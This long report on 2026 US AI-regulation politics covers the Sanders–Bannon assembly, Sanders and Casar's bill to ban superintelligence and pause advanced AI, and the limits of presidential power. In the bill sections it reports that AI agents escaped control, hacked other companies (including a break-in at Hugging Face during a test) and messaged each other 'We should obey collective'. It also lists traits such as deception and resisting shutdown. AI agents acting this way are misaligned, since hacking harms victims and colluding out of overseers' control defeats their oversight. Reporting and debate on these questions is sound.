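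If anything, he gave the companies too much credit, since neither had set itself a slower pace. Sanders's Senate office criticized AI companies more harshly in its text on his bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. It noted that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its technology outran its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI had more recently made similar promises to stop development, but argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its word. That history is a reasonable ground for wanting a law, though each promise was conditional, and a company could reply that the condition had not yet been met.

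Sanders also challenged the executives to stop funding super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, against politicians "who are fighting for serious guardrails on AI". They could have done so that afternoon. A company that asks for regulation is hard to believe if it also funds efforts to defeat the politicians who would vote for it. The challenge was therefore a fair test of the executives' statements that weekend, at least for those who were giving to such committees.

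He told the audience that he would introduce his bill with Casar the following week. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Curi's readers that Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam" on AI protections.

### Bannon's speech

Bannon opened with rare praise for Sanders, saying the senator had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". He added that they had quite different opinions of the president but were trying to rise above partisanship, "and we have to".

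Bannon's compliment covered only Sanders's description of the danger. He did not endorse the bill, and the only disagreement he acknowledged in that remark was over Trump, whom Sanders had just called ignorant. Their wider differences came out in the rest of Bannon's speech. Sanders had already finished speaking, so the audience heard no reply from him.

Bannon put China ahead of rules for American companies, both in his speech and in his priorities. He wanted the United States to act that day to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party. He called for an end to chip sales, black-market chips and what he described as a free ride on American technology. Sanders had just asked Trump to sit down with Xi and agree on a joint pause. Bannon did not present the cutoff as a way to get a treaty, though a government could in principle cut off a rival's chips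 and also negotiate with it.

He sounded much like Sanders on the power of the industry. He said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and Sanders had also called the technology billionaires "oligarchs" on September 3. He accused the heads of the AI companies of wanting to keep the profits but "socialize all the risk", including through bailouts if things went wrong. The Declaration he had signed in March also opposed such bailouts.

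Sanders treated the executives' weekend calls for a slower pace as inadequate but welcome. Bannon was more suspicious and thought the executives were trying to turn a crisis to their own advantage, according to Shepard and Birnbaum. If Bannon was right, new federal rules that the companies help write could protect them from competitors or liability, which would be a problem for Sanders's approach too.

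Bannon preferred action by the president to action by Congress, and the main reason he gave was time. He said legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" because the technology, its opportunities and the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside" were all complicated. He concluded that the answer would have to be "executive action". This was an awkward message for an event meant to push Congress to act, with several of its members on the program. The timing was also awkward, because Trump had rejected new federal guardrails the day before.

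Jobs were one of Sanders's main themes, but neither Curi nor Shepard and Birnbaum mention them in their accounts of Bannon's speech. Sanders and Bannon expressed similar views on the danger of a catastrophe.

Congressional leaders' statements that week gave some support to Bannon's view of Congress. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said lawmakers might "potentially" have to impose guardrails, but that a bill with enough votes would take some time. On the day of the assembly he ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying the United States would "lose the race". According to NPR, he also believed that the companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety. Congress was likely to spend the short session after the November elections on the Pentagon's budget.

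Sanders gained an ally in the Senate the next day, when Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI. Her support moved the Democratic left closer to his position but did not bring him and Bannon closer together. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described the two men's proposals as far apart.

### Whether they called for a stop to data centers

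Curi and Shepard and Birnbaum both described what Sanders and Bannon asked for, and neither article includes a demand from either man about data centers, the large computing sites that train and run AI. Some later accounts say the two jointly demanded a stop to AI and to data centers, but the reporting from the day does not support this.

The two news articles may have left out a passing mention of data centers by one or both men. Reporters are less likely to have missed a shared demand to stop building them, because it would have been the most specific policy the two agreed on and the obvious headline. Curi instead reported that the speakers broadly agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those safeguards should be.

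Sanders asked for limits on advanced systems only, and Bannon wanted the president to slow AI down and keep it from China, so "a stop to AI" is also a wrong summary of what they wanted.

Readers could easily but mistakenly assume that Sanders and Bannon took up the issue of data centers at the assembly. Axios had named both men in connection with the politics of data centers on September 3, and each had expressed views on the subject elsewhere. The House was also due to vote, possibly on the day of the assembly, on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data center construction. Kremer's Humans First was running a 35-stop bus tour called "Data Center Revolt", according to the World Socialist Web Site.

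### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

At noon that Tuesday, the new Pro-Human AI Coalition announced its launch from Washington in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026), published by Project Liberty, which McCourt founded. The coalition brings together more than 50 organizations on four continents, in fields that include technology, policy, research and philanthropy.

The coalition is separate from the Declaration's signatories, despite the similar name. Its co-founders include McCourt and FLI's Anthony Aguirre. FLI sits on the five-member steering committee with Project Liberty, Omidyar (a philanthropic group), Ergo Impact (a consultancy-style organization) and Mila (an AI research institute in Montreal). The coalition's members include the Atlantic Council (a foreign policy think tank), Americans for Responsible Innovation (which lobbies for AI regulation) and an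 AI governance program at the University of Oxford.

The coalition divides its work into five areas:

- coordinating policy at state, federal and international level
- designing a "Pro-Human AI stack", meaning the layers of technology for AI systems that are safe, open and fair
- helping "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China, to work together
- finding and testing messages that move people from worry to action
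- creating demand for AI products with broad economic benefits

The coalition's program differs from what either headline speaker proposed. Sanders wanted an agreement with Beijing, and Bannon wanted to shut Beijing out. The coalition plans to work with countries other than the United States and China, and to help build AI and find customers for it. A member could support all five areas and still oppose a pause, which helps explain how so many established institutions could join.

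The World Socialist Web Site reported that the assembly launched the coalition and that the coalition was targeting the state legislative sessions of January 2027. The assembly very likely did launch the coalition, given the date, the city and the people involved. Targeting the January sessions fits the coalition's interest in state policy, but it is narrower than the coalition's own description of its work. Those sessions had not opened by early December 2026, so the coalition had not yet been tested in the states.

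### The October 20 walkout

The "freeze AI" campaign, with a national walkout on October 20, belonged to another organization, Irreplaceable, although the same article reported that the assembly had launched it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited people to sign a demand, find a local walkout or host one, and argued that the people, not the heads of technology companies, should decide the future of AI.

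FLI is not among the 22 groups that Irreplaceable named as partners. Someone may well have announced the walkout from the stage, since the World Socialist Web Site had the correct date five weeks in advance. If so, many people first heard of the campaign at the assembly, but that would not make FLI, Sanders or Bannon its organizer.

The walkout was also not much of a left-right alliance. Its partners included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Gen-Z for Change, all on the left, and smaller groups that campaign only on AI, such as Stop the AI Race. Kremer's Humans First was not a partner. Activists from the left and right attended the same conference but were still running separate campaigns.

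An invitation to a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), described the demand as a pause in AI development until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. This was broader than Sanders's demand, which covered only advanced AI. It was also less exact, because it left open who would write the plan and who would decide that it was good enough to end the pause.

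The protest went ahead. Boston-area college students planned a mass walkout for a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). In San Francisco, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) described a nationwide protest calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress. By early December, neither Congress nor the companies had agreed to a freeze.

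## Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI

Eight days after the assembly, on September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and halt work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. By early December, Congress had not passed the bill and was very unlikely to do so before the session ended. Casar wanted to bring part of it back in 2027. The bill's wording shows how hard it is to write a rule against superintelligence that a court could apply.

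### From announcement to introduction

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, before releasing its text. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term usually applied to AI that equals human reasoning.

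The sponsors based their case on that summer's incidents. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted their systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July. The announcement also quoted messages the agents had sent each other, including "We should obey collective". Casar complained that the most advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck.

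The argument about bioweapons was weaker. The sponsors wrote that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and took this as proof that AI could help someone develop bioweapons that kill tens of millions. Making a weapon that spreads among people takes more than creating a virus, and the announcement didn't show that AI could help with the rest.

On September 16, the day after the assembly, Sanders and several AI experts briefed senators at the Capitol. That date comes from a photo caption in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and the article also puts the briefing in the week of the assembly. Stan placed it a week earlier, probably by mistake. The experts seem to have included Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, since their surnames appear in the URL of a story on the briefing that Stan linked to.

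Elizabeth Warren announced the same day that she supported a pause, the temporary part of Sanders's plan. Her statement is not evidence that she also supported the permanent ban on superintelligence, because a senator might want a pause simply to give regulators time to catch up.

When he proposed the bill the following week, Sanders told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the industry did not know where its technology might go next. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democratic institutions and the financial system.

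Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

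### What the bill would forbid

The bill would ban any system that meets either of two tests for superintelligence. The first compares the system's performance with that of human beings, and the second is whether it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill's performance threshold rose between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, covers AI that matches or exceeds human ability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports a higher threshold in the bill itself. Roll Call and Cappelletti also describe the introduced version as covering AI that exceeds human ability, without mentioning AI that only matches it.

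| Provision | Summary of September 3 | Bill of September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so | Beats humans in most domains or tasks |
| Danger test | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Systems under the pause | "Advanced AI", with no figure | Systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations |
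| End of the pause | The new regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models | The new department has all its staff and has set clear rules |

A system that equals people at many things would arguably have met the September 3 performance test, but it would have to be better than people at most things to meet the later one. The earlier danger test was also loose in one respect, because many things could count as "undermining" a government, including large amounts of convincing propaganda.

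The bill also bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", abilities that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and a system needs only one of them to be illegal, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The list includes the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers
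- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Stan described the last of these as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds much milder than a ban. Reason and Roll Call both describe it as prohibited, and they are probably right, since Reason worked from the text of the bill.

The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with these traits. The ban on funding could make an investor liable, and the ban on possession could apply to someone who has downloaded a freely available model, even if that person never uses the dangerous ability. The ban on deployment covers a company's internal use as well as public release. This matters to people worried about AI building better AI, because a laboratory can use a model for that purpose for months without releasing it to customers.

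The September 3 summary proposed a "corporate death penalty," which usually means forced dissolution, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The sponsors compared this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, which objected to the provision, the introduced text would also let prosecutors bring criminal charges for reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway.

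Including recklessness is defensible because developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so a company could nearly always deny that it intended to build something illegal. But a prison sentence for ignoring a risk is fair only if people can tell what the risk is, and some items on the list, such as the ability to deceive humans, are very broad.

### How the pause would work

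The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and would have no fixed end date. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

After the pause, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as a bank needs one to open. The company would submit a plan before developing a system and would need final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on scientific and technical questions. According to the September 3 summary, the department would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

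No one knows how long all this would take, but it could easily be more than a year. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its agencies joined it the following March. It opened quickly because those agencies already existed and brought their employees with them. A Department of AI would have to recruit many of its experts from the industry it regulated, which pays far more, and federal rules often take a year or more to write.

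The condition would also let a president who liked the pause prolong it by leaving posts empty. One who disliked it, as Trump surely would, could quickly fill the department with people willing to write clear but weak rules. Sanders wanted Congress to make the decision, but under his bill the executive branch would largely control when the pause ended.

The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Other tools in the September 3 summary included export controls and coordination with allies. The domestic pause would take effect regardless of these efforts, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

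### Claude Fable 5.2 and the definition of superintelligence

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model in late 2026, is a useful test of the wording. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the model scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at that time scored 2.5 percent.

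Under the September 3 wording, the question would be whether Fable 5.2 matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The index measures nearly the same thing, because it counts ties as successes. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that a model meets this standard if it equals professionals on two in five projects, in many kinds of work. Anthropic's lawyers could also plausibly reply that "across" a range means throughout it, and that the model fell short on almost 59 percent of the projects.

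The case is easier to decide under the bill's wording as introduced. If "most" means more than half and the projects are the tasks that count, Fable 5.2 is not superintelligent. It was at least as good as a professional on fewer than half of the projects, so it cannot have been better on most of them.

But because the bill says "domains or tasks", a model might be illegal even if it beat professionals on only a minority of tasks. Suppose the projects fell into ten fields of equal size, and a model did better than professionals on 60 percent of the projects in six fields and on 13 percent in the other four. It would have beaten professionals on about 41 percent of the projects overall but, by one natural way of counting, in a majority of domains.

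It is also unclear which humans AI should be compared with. The index compares it with professionals in their own fields. Most people could not complete an architect's or an animator's project, so a court that compared Fable 5.2 with an average adult might find that it outperforms the adult on most of the list. The choice of tasks matters too. In the same table, Anthropic gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of about 21 percent, although Brockman had said that Astra could qualify as AGI.

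A department could settle some of these questions by naming the tests and the human comparison group. It would need to act quickly, because a score that rose from 2.5 percent to 41.3 percent in about a year could soon pass 50 percent. An ordinary product release might then turn a legal model into a banned one, even if its abilities had improved only gradually.

The danger test is even less useful in a case like this, because no benchmark can safely measure whether a system could disempower humanity. If a system did so, it would be too late for a trial.

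The ban on precursor traits could make these questions unnecessary. In September the sponsors said that current models could automate research to build smarter AI and could get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as precursor traits. It is hard to avoid Reason magazine's conclusion that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' existing systems.

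Whether the bill covers Fable 5.2 is open to some dispute. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, and how much of the credit belongs to any one model. But the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, without specifying a degree. A model that writes and runs experiments with little human help would probably be covered.

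This leaves a contradiction in the bill. Its system of charters and approvals assumes that companies can legally build some advanced AI after the pause, yet almost any very good programming model can speed up AI research. The sponsors may expect companies to remove the forbidden abilities under the department's supervision. That could work for knowledge about weapons, but it is much harder to see how a company could keep a model good at programming while stopping it from helping with AI research, which consists largely of programming.

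### The computing threshold

The line for the pause is a number, so it is far easier to apply. An operation here is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. For most language models, researchers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

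A model that Meta gave away in 2024 would therefore have counted as advanced AI. Fable 5.2 is much more capable and came out more than two years later, so it almost certainly counts too. The pause would stop Anthropic from developing its successor. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hoped the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. A company could keep building smaller models for medical research, for example, as long as they had none of the forbidden traits.

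Near the threshold, a difference that users would hardly notice can determine whether the pause applies. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 operations, and the pause applies.

Developers could also get around the limit. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing power. If the count covers only the small model's own training, that model might stay under the limit. Developers can also let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computing power but involves no training. And as training methods improve, 10^25 operations produce a more capable system each year, so the department would have to revise the number regularly to keep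 it at the same level of danger.

### The race with China

On the day of the assembly, before the bill was introduced, Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying the United States would "lose the race". Trump made a similar argument at the United Nations the following week, saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that America was ahead of China "by a lot".

Sanders answered that the United States and China could stop together. He reminded Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and urged Trump to seek an agreement on AI with Xi Jinping. Casar argued that America should not rely on voluntary promises in the meantime, because no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it will accept.

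These replies do not fully answer Johnson's point, because the bill requires the government to seek an agreement but starts the pause whether or not it gets one. Sanders could also say that there is no benefit in being first to build something nobody can control. That is a good argument for the permanent ban, if one accepts that superintelligence would escape control, but a weaker one for the pause, which would also stop systems well below that level, including some with commercial or military value.

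Trump's boast slightly strengthens Sanders's case, because a country with a large lead can pause for a while without losing it. But nobody knows how long this pause would last, and a two-year pause would erase a lead of several months. Johnson's objection would have been much easier to answer if the bill had set a fixed end date or ended the pause if China refused to join.

### Definition and enforcement

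Some people who shared Sanders's fears thought he had gone too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously. But he did not endorse the ban, and said that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Steinhauser comes from Republican politics and had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, so a left-right campaign needed allies like him.

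In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who later appeared at the assembly, had already introduced a more measured Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a federal program to test advanced AI systems. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the program would look for AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains, and possibly modify itself to escape human control.

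That description combines several features, whereas Sanders's bill requires only one. It also describes what testers should look for, so no one would go to prison over a vague word in it. But if the program found a system that could escape control, testing alone would not stop it, and someone would still need the legal power to shut it down.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill also addresses how to enforce a limit on computing power, calling for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations takes many specialized chips, and few companies own or rent that many, so inspectors could probably find most violations inside the United States. The bans on possession and on precursor traits would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to test a huge number of models, including copies on private computers, for abilities that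 may appear only when a user gives the right instructions.

The Trump administration opposed creating a new AI regulator. On September 1 and 2, just before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios hosted G20 talks, according to the news site Forkast. All the G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments to apply their existing rules for each sector instead of creating new regulators for AI alone. This makes sense for AI in a bank or a hospital, where a regulator already exists, but it is less convincing for the danger Sanders had in mind, because no existing agency reviews a general-purpose model before its maker trains it.

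### Whether the danger is hype

Other critics thought the bill took the industry's claims too seriously. According to Axios, they see talk of doom as a kind of hype and think society should concentrate on AI's human-scale effects. A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Legislators who focus on such warnings may spend less time on chatbots that harm children or software that treats job applicants unfairly.

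Sanders is open to this criticism because he relied heavily on executives' statements. He argued that it is irresponsible to let AI companies continue if their leaders admit they are losing control. If those leaders are exaggerating, he was helping them advertise. Buyers have reason to distrust Brockman's remark about Astra, since he made it on the day OpenAI released Astra.

But some of the evidence comes from people who aren't executives. Independent researchers examined the records of the Hugging Face break-in, an actual attack with a victim. The employees who endorsed the bill were asking Congress to outlaw something their employers might build, so they were probably not trying to promote it. They could still be wrong about the likelihood of extinction, and a few statements from people who chose to sign don't show what most AI researchers think.

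Some of the bill does not depend on predictions of doom. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy might still want the government to review models that can hack into computers or help design biological weapons. The critics are right that a ban on superintelligence would do nothing about most of the harm AI causes today, but Congress could pass separate laws to address that harm.

### Status in December 2026 and Casar's smaller bill

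The Senate version of the bill is S. 5493. Roll Call and Cappelletti named no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar when they reported its introduction. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on much weaker AI rules. Other ambitious Democrats were more cautious. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for instance, signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

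Sanders kept campaigning, and his Senate office lists an October 16 op-ed titled "Don't Let Big Tech Dictate Humanity's Future". But the bill had passed neither chamber by early December, which fits Bannon's complaint that legislation is too slow. Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress met in January 2027.

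Casar was already considering a narrower bill. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this subject alone should be a priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans, according to Reason.

A smaller bill would avoid the fight over a new cabinet department. It might also find support in the industry, since Amodei had asked for limits on recursive self-improvement too. But it would still have to define what it bans. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If he borrowed the language on automating or greatly accelerating research, he would probably outlaw tools that every leading laboratory already uses. To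 avoid that, he would have to specify how much of the work AI may do before a human has to approve the next step.

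## Bannon's case for presidential action and Trump's response

Bannon had told the assembly that a law on AI would take too long, and the slow progress of Sanders's bill was consistent with that view. His own plan needed only Trump's signature, which Trump did not want to give. The day before the assembly, Trump had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". Two weeks after it, Trump and six companies announced a one-page safety accord that relied on the companies' promises, and in early December the White House set the first deadlines for keeping them. Neither the accord nor the deadlines slowed AI development or required companies to seek approval for new models.

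### Why Bannon looked to the president

Bannon expected AI's complexity to delay Congress, but it would also make an executive order hard to draft. The order would have to define which systems are dangerous, and White House lawyers would have to write that definition in weeks, without public hearings. An order mainly saves the time Congress would spend bargaining, because the president doesn't need 60 senators to accept the definition.

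The morning after the assembly, Bannon made his case for reining in AI on NPR's *Morning Edition*, whose listeners are much more liberal than his own. Inskeep (2026) interviewed him for *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed down*.

On his podcast, Bannon has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind". The main news reports of his speech did not mention jobs, but he has discussed them elsewhere. He has warned that the administration's plan to spend billions on AI infrastructure would "crush the working class", according to AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'*, which drew on an ABC News report. In June, Fortune (2026) described episode after episode of *War Room* attacking AI companies over copyright theft and jobs lost to algorithms.

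A *War Room* segment from January 2026 helps explain why Bannon blamed the companies for Trump's position. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) recounts the segment, in which Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, The Daily Signal's White House correspondent, described four coalitions competing for the president's attention. The technology coalition, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted Trump to speed up AI development. The other three opposed it out of concern for jobs, Chinese influence and the safety of children. Bannon called the dispute "by far the most vicious and probably most important fight" he had seen in Washington, according to The Daily Signal.

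If Trump's policy depends on which coalition reaches him, the people who reached him first are to blame for a bad policy. This explanation also helps Bannon politically, because he can attack the policy without attacking the president his audience supports.

Bannon's explanation fits the events of September badly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, had just called for a slower pace or endorsed one, and Trump refused. If he simply did what the AI companies wanted, he would have agreed. The explanation fits better if it refers to investors such as Andreessen, or to David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI. Even then, Trump gave his own reasons for refusing, and he had given similar ones before.

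### What he wanted Trump to order

Bannon made his most specific request in May. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter urging the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Amy Kremer, who later spoke at the assembly, and Brendan Steinhauser, who later declined to endorse Sanders's ban, also signed. Axios added that most people in the White House held the opposite view, that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light.

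Requiring approval is much stricter than requiring tests, because a company that only has to submit a model for testing can still release it after a bad result. Sanders's bill would also require government approval before release, once its pause ended, so he and Bannon were closer on this point than their speeches suggested. They disagreed about whether Congress had to create the approval system and whether development should stop while officials set it up.

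Requiring approval only before public release would miss some of the danger. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during a test. Bannon's supporters could instead ask for approval before training or internal use, but either rule would require much closer supervision of the laboratories.

Bannon was less specific at the assembly than in the letter. He wanted executive action to slow AI down, but the accounts by Curi, Shepard and Birnbaum and Stan do not quote him naming a threshold, a responsible agency, an end date or a penalty. They also do not mention a law that would give Trump the power to act. The two FLI texts Bannon had signed add more goals, but neither makes the president responsible for them. He gave the most detail about his proposal to cut China off from American chips and technology.

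The missing legal basis is a serious gap because a bill can create the power it needs, while a presidential order must rely on an existing law or the Constitution. If a company challenges the order, a court will first ask where the president got the authority to issue it.

### The powers a president already has

Several laws would give a president some control over AI developers, although Congress passed them for other purposes.

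| Power | What a president could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Demand information about training and safety tests; give defense contracts priority for chips and computing power; let competitors coordinate | Congress meant it to increase production, so using it to forbid production would invite a lawsuit |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Declare an emergency and block dealings with foreign investors, customers or suppliers | The threat must come largely from abroad, and the act does not reach a purely American training run |
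| Federal purchasing rules | Buy AI only from developers that accept outside tests or government approval | A company can refuse and give up its federal sales |
| Export controls | Restrict sales of chips and some technology abroad | They do not limit what a company builds and uses at home |

In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report the training of any model that took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders's bill, and to share their safety test results. The order did not give officials the power to block a model.

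Another part of the same act would help with the antitrust problem Amodei raised in his September essay. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defense and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Trump could offer the AI companies a similar agreement without a vote in Congress, but he could not force them to join.

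Emergency powers would be weaker in practice than they sound. On the last full day of his first term, in January 2021, Trump used them to order rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. A president could similarly use them to find out which foreigners are training large models on American computers. But the emergency law covers foreign threats, and a San Francisco company that trains a model with its own staff for its own customers poses a domestic one. The courts have also become less willing to read the law broadly. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs.

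Purchasing rules are probably the most practical way to carry out the May letter by presidential order. Trump used them on AI in July 2025, when he told agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality. He could just as easily tell them to buy only from companies that submit their most powerful models for government testing. The rule's force would depend on how much a company valued federal contracts, and one with hundreds of millions of private customers might decide to do without them. Courts also look for a connection between a purchasing rule and the government's needs as a buyer. Several blocked Biden's requirement that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19.

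A direct order to stop training would have the weakest legal basis of all. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because no law had given him that power. If Trump ordered a laboratory to shut down a training run, it could make much the same argument and ask a judge to suspend the order while the case went on.

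### An order and a law against the same company

TikTok, the video app that then had a Chinese owner, allows a fair comparison of the two routes because the government tried both. In August 2020, Trump issued an order against it under the emergency law. Two federal judges blocked the main restrictions within three months, partly because that law protects the exchange of information. Biden withdrew the order in 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required the owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025.

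Congress can move faster than Bannon suggests when its leaders agree. The TikTok law took about seven weeks from its introduction in the House to Biden's signature. But lawmakers had been arguing about TikTok for years, and the law dealt with one app and made one main demand. A law on advanced AI would have to cover many companies and define what makes a system dangerous, so it would almost certainly take longer.

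The law's later history is less encouraging for supporters of legislation. When Trump returned to office that January, he told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the delay several times during 2025. A statute also depends on a president's willingness to act, though less than an order does. It stays in force if a president ignores it, and a later president can enforce it without going back to Congress. Congress can also let states or injured people sue, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the White House alone.

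Only Congress could provide some of what Sanders wanted, including new crimes with prison sentences and a new department with its own budget. An executive order is better suited to rules with numbers that quickly go out of date, such as computing thresholds, because the president can change them in an afternoon. Congress could get much of that benefit by letting an agency adjust the numbers.

Executive orders on AI had already proved easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In December 2025, he issued an order against the state AI laws that Bannon had helped save that summer. This record is the best reason to doubt Bannon's plan. Even if Trump had signed the order Bannon wanted, he or a later president could have been persuaded to withdraw it.

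### Trump's answer in September

Trump rejected the slowdown days after the executives proposed it. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

In a series of social media posts on Monday, September 14, Trump called the existential fears about AI a hoax and ruled out new federal guardrails. Shepard and Birnbaum summarized his reasons as AI's importance to the American economy and the need to stay ahead of China. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

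In this remark Trump, like Bannon, treated the president's judgment as the main protection against the dangers of AI. Bannon wanted Trump to use that judgment to restrain the companies, while Trump thought his presence in the White House was enough. Neither answer offers much reassurance to someone who worries about a president's judgment or about who comes next.

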